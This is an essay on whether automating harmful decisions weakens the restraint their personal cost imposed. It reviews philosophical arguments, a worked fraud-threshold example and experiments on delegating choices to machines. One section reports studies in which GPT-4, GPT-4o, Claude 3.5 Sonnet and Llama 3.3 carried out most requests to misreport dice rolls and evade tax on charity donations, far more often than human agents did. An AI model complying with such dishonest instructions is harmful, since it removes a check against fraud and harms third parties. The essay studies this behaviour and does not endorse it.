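# Does Automating Costly Decisions Remove the Restraint That Their Cost Imposed?

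## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, propose or carry out decisions that people used to make themselves. Most of these decisions are routine, but some do serious harm, such as when a company fires a worker, an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, a welfare agency accuses a claimant of fraud, or an army bombs a house. Harmful decisions like these used to burden the person who made them as well. A manager had to sit through the meeting with the worker, and a fraud investigator had to read the file and answer for the accusation if it turned out false.

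Critics of automation argue that such costs were useful, because people who bear them think harder about a decision and hold back when the case for it is weak. The unease is older than modern AI. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports that a 1979 IBM presentation included a slide with the argument that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision.

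The claim has three steps. First, automation lowers the personal cost of a decision to the person who makes it, which may be distress, time and effort, exposure to blame, or the risk that others refuse to carry it out. Second, lower personal cost reduces deliberation, meaning the time and attention a person gives to a single case, including the search for reasons not to act. Third, less deliberation reduces restraint, so people act more often when the grounds are weak.

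Each step in the argument could be wrong even if the others are right. Software might leave a manager as distressed as before. A caseworker who saves an hour on easy files might spend it on the hard ones. And thinking longer might only help people justify what they already meant to do.

### Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiation specialist, made the plainest case for cost as a restraint in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981. An officer follows the American president everywhere with the codes for launching nuclear weapons. *Presidential murder as a deterrent to nuclear war*, a blog post on Fisher's article, recounts that he was troubled by what he called the problem of distancing. The president would weigh a launch in a staff meeting, in jargon that obscured the deaths. Fisher proposed putting the code in a capsule next to the heart of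 a volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher wrote that the president "has to look at someone and realize what death is."

The scheme works only by distressing the president, since it gives him no new information about the enemy. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled, and objected that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, so that he might never push the button. Task & Purpose adds that many commentators think the scheme would ruin the credibility of deterrence, because a threat frightens nobody if the person making it could not carry it out.

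Both objections arise because the scheme requires the president to kill one person whether the warning of an attack is solid or doubtful. This requirement discourages doubtful launches more, because the president is then least sure that the killing is worth it, but it also discourages justified ones. Whether it distorts or corrects the decision depends on how ready the president was to launch beforehand. Fisher thought distance had already made launching too easy.

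### The dispute today

The current form of the argument comes from *The cost of hollowing out human accountability*, an April 2026 Fast Company article by the entrepreneur and author Faisal Hoque. He begins with the 20 seconds taken to approve a target for a military strike and the 1.2 seconds taken to deny a health insurance claim. He argues that the difficulty of such weighty decisions is "a feature, not a bug", because it makes people "pause, question, and push back". Without it, he argues, they stop questioning because the system seems to have decided already, and dissent disappears.

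Hoque says openly that he wants the human to stay human even if that makes decisions slower and less accurate. He seems to underestimate this concession, since a less accurate reviewer also kills the wrong people and denies the wrong claims. His evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion. The seconds reviewers spend on each case show how little they deliberate now, but not how much they deliberated before or whether their decisions got worse. He is right, though, to ask managers, in a checklist he calls the Weight Test, how they would know that their reviewers had become rubber stamps and whether they are measuring it.

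The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), defends a different claim, that people lose something when AI takes over a high-stakes decision, even if it always reaches the conclusion that human experts would have reached. In her view they lose recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply as human moral agents. A patient whose insurer won't cover a life-saving treatment deserves to have someone endorse that judgment in their particular case, knowing how it will affect their life. A doctor who passes on a program's output hasn't done that. Susienka focuses on judges, doctors and citizens, who already owe duties to the people concerned, and argues that people have a right to a human decision in at least some such cases.

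No error rate could refute her main argument, and for the same reason it can't count as evidence that automation weakens restraint. But she also makes two testable predictions. The first is that feeling the weight of each judgment keeps people reflecting on whether a punishment is proportionate. The second is that people with the power to override an AI would rarely use it, because of the psychological pressure to conform and their employer's interest in speed.

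The opposing view comes from John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) starts from decisions in which two obligations cannot both be met, as when a physician can save only one of two patients and will regret either choice. People cope with such choices by pretending that no conflict exists, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the guilt. Danaher stresses the dark side of taking responsibility, which includes scapegoating and punishment for outcomes that nobody could have made right. Handing the choice to other people often moves the suffering to them, and his example is Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. He argues that delegating to a machine causes less suffering because the machine doesn't suffer, provided that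 society accepts a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no person answers.

One objection is that the hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are still responsible for what it does, because they chose the machine. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when the choice itself is not. Two farmers who take a boundary dispute to an arbitrator, for example, have done nothing wrong, however hard the ruling is. Another objection is that companies will launder their agency by hiding their part in a harm behind a complicated system. Danaher accepts that this is a danger, and wants people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice really is tragic. He also limits his case to systems that people have good reason to trust.

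Danaher and Hoque disagree less than it first appears. In a true triage case, the physician can't show restraint, because holding back also lets someone die. A fraud investigation is different because the claimant either committed fraud or didn't, and the investigator can leave the claimant alone if the evidence is poor. Cases between these two are harder to classify. Danaher counts many decisions about scarce public resources as tragic, and an insurer could describe every denial that way.

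Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, go further and extend the argument to decisions that aren't tragic. They imagine a government that can process applications for financial aid with human officials or with an equally accurate AI system. Either way, some applicants will wrongly get nothing. With human officials, somebody is also responsible for the wrong, and they argue that this is bad for that official, both because it brings blame and guilt and even if nobody ever finds out. This gives the government a reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it. The argument depends on the assumption that the system is as accurate as the officials. If fear of blame keeps officials careful, it probably does the same for the people who choose and tune the system, so a government that removes the blame can't assume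 that the system will stay as accurate.

### Which costs software removes

Software removes time and effort most reliably. When a program reads the file and drafts the refusal, the official only has to click. The official could still read the file, but may not because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this bias in a military setting as overreliance and misplaced offloading of judgment, and Danaher attributes it to people's wish to save themselves mental work. Regardless of anyone's conscience, staff time also sets a capacity limit on how many cases an organisation can decide, and software raises that limit.

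How much distress a decision causes someone depends on their role in it. A manager who must still break the news gets little relief from having a program choose who receives it. Danaher discusses the argument that automation can make a hard choice starker, because whoever writes the rule must spell out a trade-off that human judges used to leave vague. But that person faces the choice once, and the rule then decides thousands of cases, so distress per case falls even if writing the rule is distressing.

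Automation's effect on blame is the hardest to judge. An official can blame the system, as the IBM slide's warning implies. But the law scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warned in 2019 that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when a system fails even though they control little of it. Such a supervisor takes more blame than before, though it may come too late to prompt any care. Blame also doesn't always discourage harm. A judge who releases a defendant takes the blame if that person offends again, so the judge has a personal interest in detention.

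The risk of refusal exists only while a decision needs other people to carry it out. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that soldiers and employees are often expected to question illegal or unethical orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to avert nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can allow the same kind of disobedience. Software could in principle refuse too. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, which compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But whether software refuses depends on what its developer chose to train, and a commander who buys a weapon that wasn't trained to refuse doesn't face that risk.

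### Does friction make people think?

Friction is anything that makes a decision slow, laborious or unpleasant to make, whether by design or not. Researchers in human-computer interaction add friction on purpose, and their work comes closest to directly testing the second link.

Making people reason about a problem before they see the AI's recommendation can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, according to the research that *Who Thinks First?* (2026) reviews, but it often makes the tool harder to use. More friction isn't always better. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites work on conversational systems in which a moderate amount worked best. With too little friction people skimmed, and with too much they only felt the burden. These studies give the second link some support, but they test whether people catch bad advice, which is not quite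 the same as whether they hold back from hurting someone. A pause on a screen is also very different from a sleepless night before a layoff.

Designed friction has one advantage over Fisher's knife, because it can be limited to doubtful cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes "selective friction", in which a yellow flag appears only when the model's prediction is uncertain. The design assumes trained users and honest estimates of uncertainty. If both hold, the flag, unlike guilt or paperwork, slows people down when the grounds for a decision are weak and not when they are strong.

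### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 1,000 benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The strength of the evidence against them is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the percentage chance that an accusation is false is 100 minus the strength. At strength 90, for example, one accusation in ten is false.

A strict decider who acts only above 80 acts 200 times, in cases with an average strength of 90, so she is right 180 times and wrong 20 times. A lax decider who acts above 40 acts 600 times, at an average strength of 70, so he is right 420 times and wrong 180 times. For any threshold *t*, the number of actions is 10 × (100 − *t*) and the number of errors is (100 − *t*)² / 20. Errors grow with the square of the number of actions, so three times the actions bring nine times the errors. Of the lax decider's 400 extra actions, 160 are mistakes, a rate of 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent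 across all his actions.

The lax decider does catch more fraud. Of the 1,000 cases, 500 call for action, and he misses 80 of them while the strict decider misses 320. When false accusations are counted too, he makes 260 mistakes and she makes 340. Her threshold is better only if a false accusation is much worse than a missed fraud. At strength 80 the odds are four to one that acting is right, so 80 is the correct threshold for someone who thinks a wrongful action is four times as bad as a wrongful omission. A threshold of 40 suits someone who thinks it is only two-thirds as bad. That lower threshold might be acceptable for a bank that blocks a card for an hour while it checks a purchase, but it is hard to defend for an accusation of fraud and even harder to defend for an air strike.

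Personal cost raises the threshold, and can raise it too high. At a threshold of 95, the agency would falsely accuse almost nobody but would miss about 451 of the 500 cases that call for action.

Now suppose software improves the evidence. In half the cases at every level of strength, it finds a record that settles the matter. The agency acts on the settled cases that warrant action, drops the other settled cases, and applies its old threshold to the rest.

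| Threshold | Evidence | Actions | Wrongful | Rightful | Share wrongful | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | old | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% | 320 |
| 40 | old | 600 | 180 | 420 | 30% | 80 |
| 80 | better | 350 | 10 | 340 | 3% | 160 |
| 40 | better | 550 | 90 | 460 | 16% | 40 |

If the threshold stays at 80, accusations rise by three quarters and wrongful accusations fall by half. The agency is as restrained as before, though an observer who counted only accusations would conclude otherwise. If the agency buys the same software but lets its threshold slip to 40, wrongful accusations rise from 20 to 90, even though the evidence has improved. The vendor can then truthfully advertise better evidence even though more people are wrongly accused. To measure the effect of the lost restraint, a critic should compare those 90 wrongful accusations with the 10 that the same software would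 have produced at the old threshold.

### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

When harmful decisions multiply after an organisation automates them, lost restraint is one possible cause, and better information is another, as the example shows. Managers may also have set profit targets that reward denials, or ministers may have ordered savings, and volume would then have risen with or without the software. Or the software may have lifted a capacity limit. An agency that has staff for only 200 cases and takes the strongest first will produce the first row of the table even if its staff have no scruples, and software can move it to the second row by letting it handle more cases.

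Targets and orders only partly compete with the claim as explanations. Making decisions easier doesn't by itself make anyone want to fire people, so the claim also requires some pressure to act, which a target or an order can supply. It predicts that the same pressure produced fewer actions when each one was harder to take.

A rise in the number of decisions is weak evidence, because any of these explanations could produce it. Time spent per case is better evidence because it measures deliberation, but it has to be compared with a figure from before the software was introduced. A short review is also harmless when the software really has resolved the case.

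The reversal rate, the share of challenged or reviewed decisions that are overturned, is the most useful measure for telling better information from lost restraint. In the example, an auditor who reviewed accusations at random would see the rate fall from 10 per cent to 3 if only the evidence improved, and rise to 30 if only the threshold dropped. But real reversal rates mostly come from appeals, and the people who appeal aren't a random sample. If only those with the strongest grounds appeal, even a careful agency will have a high reversal rate. A high rate from a handful of appeals is therefore little evidence about the decisions nobody appealed, and it helps to know how many people appealed and how the cases for review were chosen.

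A comparison group can test whether targets and orders explain the rise. If similar offices face the same pressure without the software and their numbers stay flat, the pressure alone can't explain it. The capacity limit is harder to rule out, because software cuts staff time per case, which both limits capacity and burdens the person deciding. One clue is whether the office had a backlog. If staff had hours to spare and still left weak cases alone, something other than capacity was holding them back. Another clue is what happens in an office that hires more people instead of buying software. If its volume rises just as much while time per case stays the same, capacity is the better explanation. If time per case falls sharply in an organisation under pressure to act more, but wrongful actions do not increase, the third link in the chain does not hold.

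## Experiments on people who act through a machine

Real organisations usually lack a comparison group, but researchers can create one in a laboratory by giving everyone the same temptation and letting only some of them act through a machine. Participants can usually gain a small sum of money by lying or by splitting money selfishly.

These experiments grew out of research on people who act through other people. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang found that many people who share money fairly when they know how their choice affects the other person act selfishly when they can avoid finding out. They used the term "moral wiggle room" for ambiguity that lets people act selfishly and still think well of themselves. In 2010 John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber found that people kept more money when they picked an agent to divide it than when they divided it themselves.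 Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed in 2012 that delegating an unfair choice also shifts the blame, since those it hurts punish the delegator less. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews later work in which delegating also eased guilt and regret.

A machine might serve this purpose better or worse than a person. Nobody can punish a machine in the delegator's place, but a machine is less likely to object.

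### Cheating at dice

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this question. In the basic task, a participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

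The first study had 597 participants. Some reported their die rolls themselves, and the others had a machine report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. One group wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "if the roll is two, report six". Another group chose whether to train the machine on example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest. The third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

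About 95 per cent of the people who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose training data and 15 per cent of those who set the dial. In a second study, with 801 people, delegating was optional. About half of those with the option took it, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

The matching results of the two studies rule out the explanation that machines simply attract people who would have cheated anyway. Participants in the first study had no choice about using the machine, and they still cheated more. Having no choice also makes them more like the staff of an insurer or a welfare agency, who rarely choose their own software.

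Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. But honesty still fell by about 20 points among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not predicted. The number of lies may matter as well as how explicit they are. Two of the ten rolls were sixes, so people who reported for themselves had to lie eight times to earn the maximum, while a single dial setting applied to all ten rolls. In real decisions, too, software often replaces many separate choices with a single setting.

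The dial increased cheating, but part of the drop in honesty from 50 to 15 per cent probably reflects how much harder it was to count as honest. Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they put the dial at one end, so someone who picked one of its seven positions at random would have about a 14 per cent chance of counting as honest. Participants weren't choosing at random, though. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement on the research, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose maximum profit, while chance would put only a sixth of them there. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

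The researchers also asked participants about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, and found no clear pattern in the answers. They therefore inferred the first step of the claim, that acting through a machine lowers the personal cost, from the cheating rather than observing it directly.

### Machines that do as they are told

To compare human and machine delegates fairly, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, since people don't usually instruct each other by turning a dial. Participants wrote one set for a person and one for a chatbot. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person.

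The difference between human and machine agents appeared when they carried out the instructions. Another 975 people acted as human agents, and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer had wanted. When the writer wanted full cheating, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave people the instructions meant for chatbots and gave chatbots those meant for people, so the wording can't explain it.

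This is good evidence about one personal restraint, the risk that others refuse. A hundred requests for full cheating would produce about 42 full cheats through people and 93 through GPT-4, even if the people making the requests felt equally guilty in both cases. Many of the human agents who refused gave up money to follow a rule about dice.

Lying about dice costs only the researchers money, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a tax task in which lying reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the charity. On average, the 695 people in the final sample wanted a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and a machine to declare 82.9 per cent. That difference was statistically significant, but outside readers of the instructions couldn't detect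 it. The gap in obedience was again much larger, as human agents complied with 26 per cent of the requests for full evasion and machines with 61 per cent.

The researchers tested four models released in 2023 or 2024: GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. When people asked for full cheating at dice, Llama complied 79 per cent of the time and each of the others 98 per cent. These figures come from a later run than the one in which GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) or at the end of the user's message.

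GPT-4 became mostly honest under every version. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. On the tax task, warnings in the user's message worked well on every model except Llama. The researchers admit that someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add a ban on cheating to their own request.

These compliance rates come from old models, and current ones may behave differently. Hua and Innes (2026), in *AI as an Agent*, have registered a trial in which ChatGPT 5 acts for one of two people in games about money, under instructions that vary in how much weight they give the other person's interests. The results from the first two dice studies should hold up better as models change, because the machines in them were simple programs and the dishonesty was the participants' own.

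After trying the task themselves and through both kinds of agent, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. An employer or a government agency can override that preference.

### Handing over a hard choice

In surveys, people mostly say that machines shouldn't make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech suspected that people would feel differently if the decision were their own. Their two studies, with 5,639 participants in total, offered a choice between two charities. A $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation would buy vitamin A for seven children. The net was the default if a participant did nothing for 20 seconds. When the choice was real, the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

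Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to a delegate, but they would then never learn the outcome. The delegate was another participant for some and an AI for others, and the researchers didn't tell participants how good either was. Most people in every group decided for themselves, but more delegated to the AI than to a person. In the first study, of 800 people who were mostly students, 17 per cent delegated to the AI and 6.75 per cent to a person. In larger German and American samples, 27.8 per cent delegated to the AI and 18.3 per cent to a person.

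People may have trusted the AI more. Hüholt and Szech tested another possibility, that people raise their opinion of the AI because they want an excuse to delegate. In the second study they told some participants that the donation was hypothetical, and asked everyone to rate how well an AI can make such decisions. A settled opinion shouldn't depend on whether the donation is real. Among participants whose delegate was an AI, the average rating was 2.63 out of 5 for hypothetical donations and 2.81 for real ones. Participants whose delegate was a person rated the AI 2.47 on average in both cases.

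Delegation moved in the same direction. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it hard to justify passing a moral choice to a stranger, but much easier to tell themselves that a machine will choose better.

The ratings rose by less than a fifth of a point, and there is an innocent explanation. Participants who hear that researchers will let an AI direct real donations have some reason to think it is competent, and a hypothetical question gives them no such reason. The motives that people stated in the first study don't settle whether they were deceiving themselves or honestly trusted the AI. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44 per cent said it would decide better and 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated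 to a person, 4 per cent gave the first reason and 44 per cent the second, though there were only about 27 of them.

The study supports the first step of the claim more than the third. People who delegated reported feeling about three quarters of a point less responsible on the five-point scale, and a further quarter of a point less if the delegate was an AI. Hüholt and Szech can't say whether delegating reduced the feeling or whether people who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate. The study barely tests restraint, since both donations help children and neither is poorly justified. The choice is closer to Danaher's triage cases, where sparing the chooser some distress may be a good thing.

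### When only some people choose the machine

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) used the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money between themselves and another person, who has to accept the result. The person dividing the $10 could involve ChatGPT, which would carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 per cent did so, although it made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others.

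ChatGPT may have made its users less generous, or the people who chose to use it might have given less anyway. Suppose that of 100 people, the 35 who use ChatGPT give $2 each and the other 65 give $4, for an average of $3.30. If the 35 would have given $2 without ChatGPT, the average hasn't changed and the recipients have lost nothing. If they would have given $4, ChatGPT has lowered the average from $4 to $3.30. The gap between users and non-users is $2 in either case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to compare everyone who had the option of using ChatGPT with a similar group who didn't, or assign its use at random.

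Tontrup and Sprigman have a partial answer. Prosocial people, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT, so it doesn't seem to have attracted mainly selfish people. They also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT under the same procedure, to separate the effect of a seemingly responsible agent from that of mere distance. Still, generous people who felt like keeping the money that day might have been especially likely to use ChatGPT. The 35 per cent figure is solid evidence that many people will accept a delay to involve an AI in an awkward decision, but the smaller gifts are weaker evidence that the AI changed what they did.

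### Who gets the blame

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether other people accept delegation to a machine as an excuse, using 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm that the researchers had set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person affected could then raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4.

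After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received €0.85 on average, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. When the delegate was a human, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. The averages were positive even after a failure, so the "punishment" was a smaller reward.

This is weak evidence that machines deflect blame. The result for the algorithm only just reached significance (p = 0.041), and it was one of four such comparisons. People who delegated to the algorithm also received more after a success, €2.70 compared with €2.38, a difference that was nearly as large but not significant. The recipients may just have liked the decision to use the algorithm. Participants didn't exploit the leniency either. Although 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, that difference could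 easily be due to chance.

People who delegate decisions to a machine may not expect leniency for it. In several games about cooperation and trust, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) found that participants delegated 42 per cent of decisions to an AI when the other players couldn't see that they had delegated, and 38 per cent when they could. Delegating can shift blame to the AI only if others know about it, so the lower rate when it was visible suggests that participants worried more about looking bad for delegating than they hoped to gain from shifting blame.

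Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that working with an AI can increase a person's share of the blame. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a bank employee who worked with either another human or an AI. The pair had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing showed which of them had caused it. Participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale, whether they imagined themselves as the employee or judged someone else. The researchers think people see an AI as bound by its instructions, so the human seems like the only one who could have acted differently.

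Accepting responsibility for an imaginary loan has no consequences, and the researchers did not preregister the studies. But the effect appeared in all four, even when people judged themselves and one would expect them to make excuses. This finding may be compatible with the German result. Feier and colleagues' delegators handed over the whole task, and everyone could tell that the algorithm had failed. In the bank, the human and the AI worked together, and nobody knew who was at fault. A caseworker who approves a program's proposals is more like the bank employee, which makes Yeung's warning about moral crumple zones more plausible. Neither team tested whether people who expect such blame take more care beforehand.

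### When acting through a machine makes people kinder

In several experiments, people showed more restraint when they acted through a machine, the opposite of what critics of automation would predict. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, studied a social dilemma, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Across five experiments, 1,225 volunteers decided how a car should behave, either as its driver or by programming a self-driving car in advance.

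In the first experiment, as Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes it, 96 participants each played with three other people and decided whether to run the air conditioning when the car stopped. Running it was comfortable but wasted energy. Over ten rounds, half decided in the moment and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, whether they were selfish or generous.

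The researchers ran the other experiments to find out why. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that programming made the selfish short-term reward matter less to people. The effect persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract version without cars. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect more selfishness. He thinks that having to decide in advance made people consider their choices more carefully.

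If he is right, automation can make people deliberate more, which is the reverse of the claim's second step. The result also complicates Fisher's idea that feeling something at the moment of decision would hold the president back. In the car, what people feel at that moment is the heat, and it makes them selfish. Deciding in advance weakens both the feelings that restrain people and the feelings that make them selfish, so whether it helps depends on which had the stronger effect.

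*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found that people who programmed a vehicle in advance cooperated more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found a similar effect in a game where a group must raise enough money together or its members risk losing what they have kept. Participants picked a ready-made agent to play for them. An earlier version, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), lists five types of agent. Three contributed a fixed amount, which could be nothing, and two responded to what had happened in the game. The researchers labelled the agents only with letters and didn't call any of them fair. Groups that delegated contributed more and reached the target more often, even though participants wrongly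 believed that the agents would contribute less than people. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed agents with human players.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, suggests that anger and disappointment have less effect because people can't change course in response to what the others do once their agent is playing. This explanation fits the collective-risk game, but it can't fully explain de Melo and colleagues' results, because their effect persisted when people could reprogram the car.

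The newest evidence is mixed. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, who also led the dice research, are comparing people's own choices with delegated ones in four games. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), an account by their research centre, RC Trust, gives the first results of a programme planned for 3,200 participants. Delegating to an AI increased generosity in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the other three: the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other; the stag hunt, where cooperating pays only if the other player does too; and the snowdrift game, where each player would rather the other did the work but both lose if nobody does it.

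Two of these results are in the opposite direction from earlier ones. Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who involved an AI in the dictator game gave less, and de Melo and colleagues found more cooperation in a game much like the prisoner's dilemma. RC Trust gives no effect sizes, so it is too early to say which findings will hold up. But citing only the dice experiments as proof that machines corrupt people leaves out a good deal of the evidence.

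### Does the form of instruction explain the split?

The comparison across studies doesn't support the idea that people behave worse when they don't have to say exactly what the machine should do. The dice experiments do fit that explanation, since honesty fell from 75 to 15 per cent as the instructions became vaguer.

| Study | Task | How people instructed the machine | Behaviour when delegating |
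|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Dice | Explicit rules | Less honest |
| Köbis and colleagues | Dice | Choice of training data | Less honest |
| Köbis and colleagues | Dice | A goal on a dial | Much less honest |
| De Melo and colleagues | Air conditioning | Choices programmed in advance | More cooperative |
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues | Collective risk | Choice of a ready-made agent | More cooperative |

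People who gave explicit instructions behaved worse in the dice game but better in the car experiment. People who picked from a short menu behaved worse when it listed training data but better when it listed agents. Deciding in advance doesn't distinguish the studies either, since the people who wrote rules for the dice game also did so beforehand. Terrucha and Köbis use rules, goals, training data and written prompts in their games, but so far they have reported differences only between games.

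Two other differences seem more promising. The first is how people behave without a machine. When 95 per cent of people are honest on their own, delegation can hardly make them more honest, and anything that confuses or distances them will show up as a decline. A game in which many people are selfish to begin with leaves room for improvement. The second is whether good behaviour is profitable. Falsely reporting a six always pays, but cooperating in a group can also be profitable if others cooperate too, so a person who programs a cooperative car may be acting more from self-interest than from kindness. Participants in Terrucha and Köbis's games were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more, which suggests that many of them were thinking about money.

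The form of instruction still matters a great deal when an act is plainly wrong and profitable, and much of the worry about automation in companies is about such acts. A manager who tells software to cut costs by a tenth is giving an instruction closer to the dial than to the rules, and never has to write down which customers will lose out. Köbis and colleagues give the example of a rent-setting algorithm that was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" and allegedly fixed prices unlawfully.

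### From a few cents to a job or a life

The most anyone could gain by cheating at dice was 25 cents, and nobody in these experiments lost a job, went without treatment or died. Köbis and colleagues point out that the dice task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but those are all small, private dishonesties. A manager who fires someone usually keeps none of the money saved, is acting lawfully, and may have to face the person afterwards.

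Higher stakes could weaken the effect, because people who cheat through a machine for 25 cents may do so only because the lie is trivial, and may stop when a life depends on it. Or they could strengthen it, because a layoff involves much more distress to escape than a dice game. The donation studies hint that higher stakes strengthen the effect. Delegation to the AI rose slightly when the donation became real, and in the second study 41 per cent of the people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 per cent of those who found it very easy. Hüholt and Szech also cite an experiment with a fictional layoff in which relief from responsibility was people's main motive for delegating to an AI. But moving from a hypothetical donation to a real one of $5 or $7 raises the stakes far less than moving from there to an air strike would.

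The finding about obedience is the easiest to apply outside the experiments, because it doesn't depend on how guilty people feel about a few cents. If more than half of human agents wouldn't fully cheat at dice for a stranger, even when they lost money by refusing, some would presumably refuse an order to do something far worse. Software that complies removes the chance of refusal, whatever the stakes. However, people in real organisations also risk their careers by refusing, so they may refuse less often than paid volunteers online.

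These experiments are least informative about decisions based on weak evidence. A participant in the dice game knows what the die showed, so every false report is a lie. A fraud investigator, however, can accuse an innocent person without lying, by not reading the file closely enough. The studies mostly recorded what people chose, not how long they thought about it, so they largely leave the second step of the claim untested. Experiments on people who review a machine's advice come closer to testing it.

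## Drone strikes and the decision to use force

With armed drones, human lives are at stake rather than a few cents. A military drone is an aircraft that a crew flies by remote control, often from another continent. The United States developed drones for surveillance during the Cold War. According to *Reevaluating U.S. Targeted Killing Policy* (DePetris, 2022), they became able to carry out lethal strikes just as al-Qaeda's 2001 attacks created a demand for such strikes.

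Drones remove the physical danger to the side that uses them, but they leave the decision to people, unlike the AI systems that have proposed targets in more recent wars. A president or commander still gives the order, and a pilot still fires the missile. Drone strikes can therefore show whether people use force more readily when it puts their own side in less danger, but not what happens when part of the decision is automated.

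Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because somebody else bears the cost. A driver with good insurance, for example, might park on a rougher street. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps applied the idea to drones in a 2012 New York Times essay, *The Moral Hazard of Drones*. They began with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and soon seduces the queen. They argued that a government that can kill without losing soldiers faces a similar temptation.

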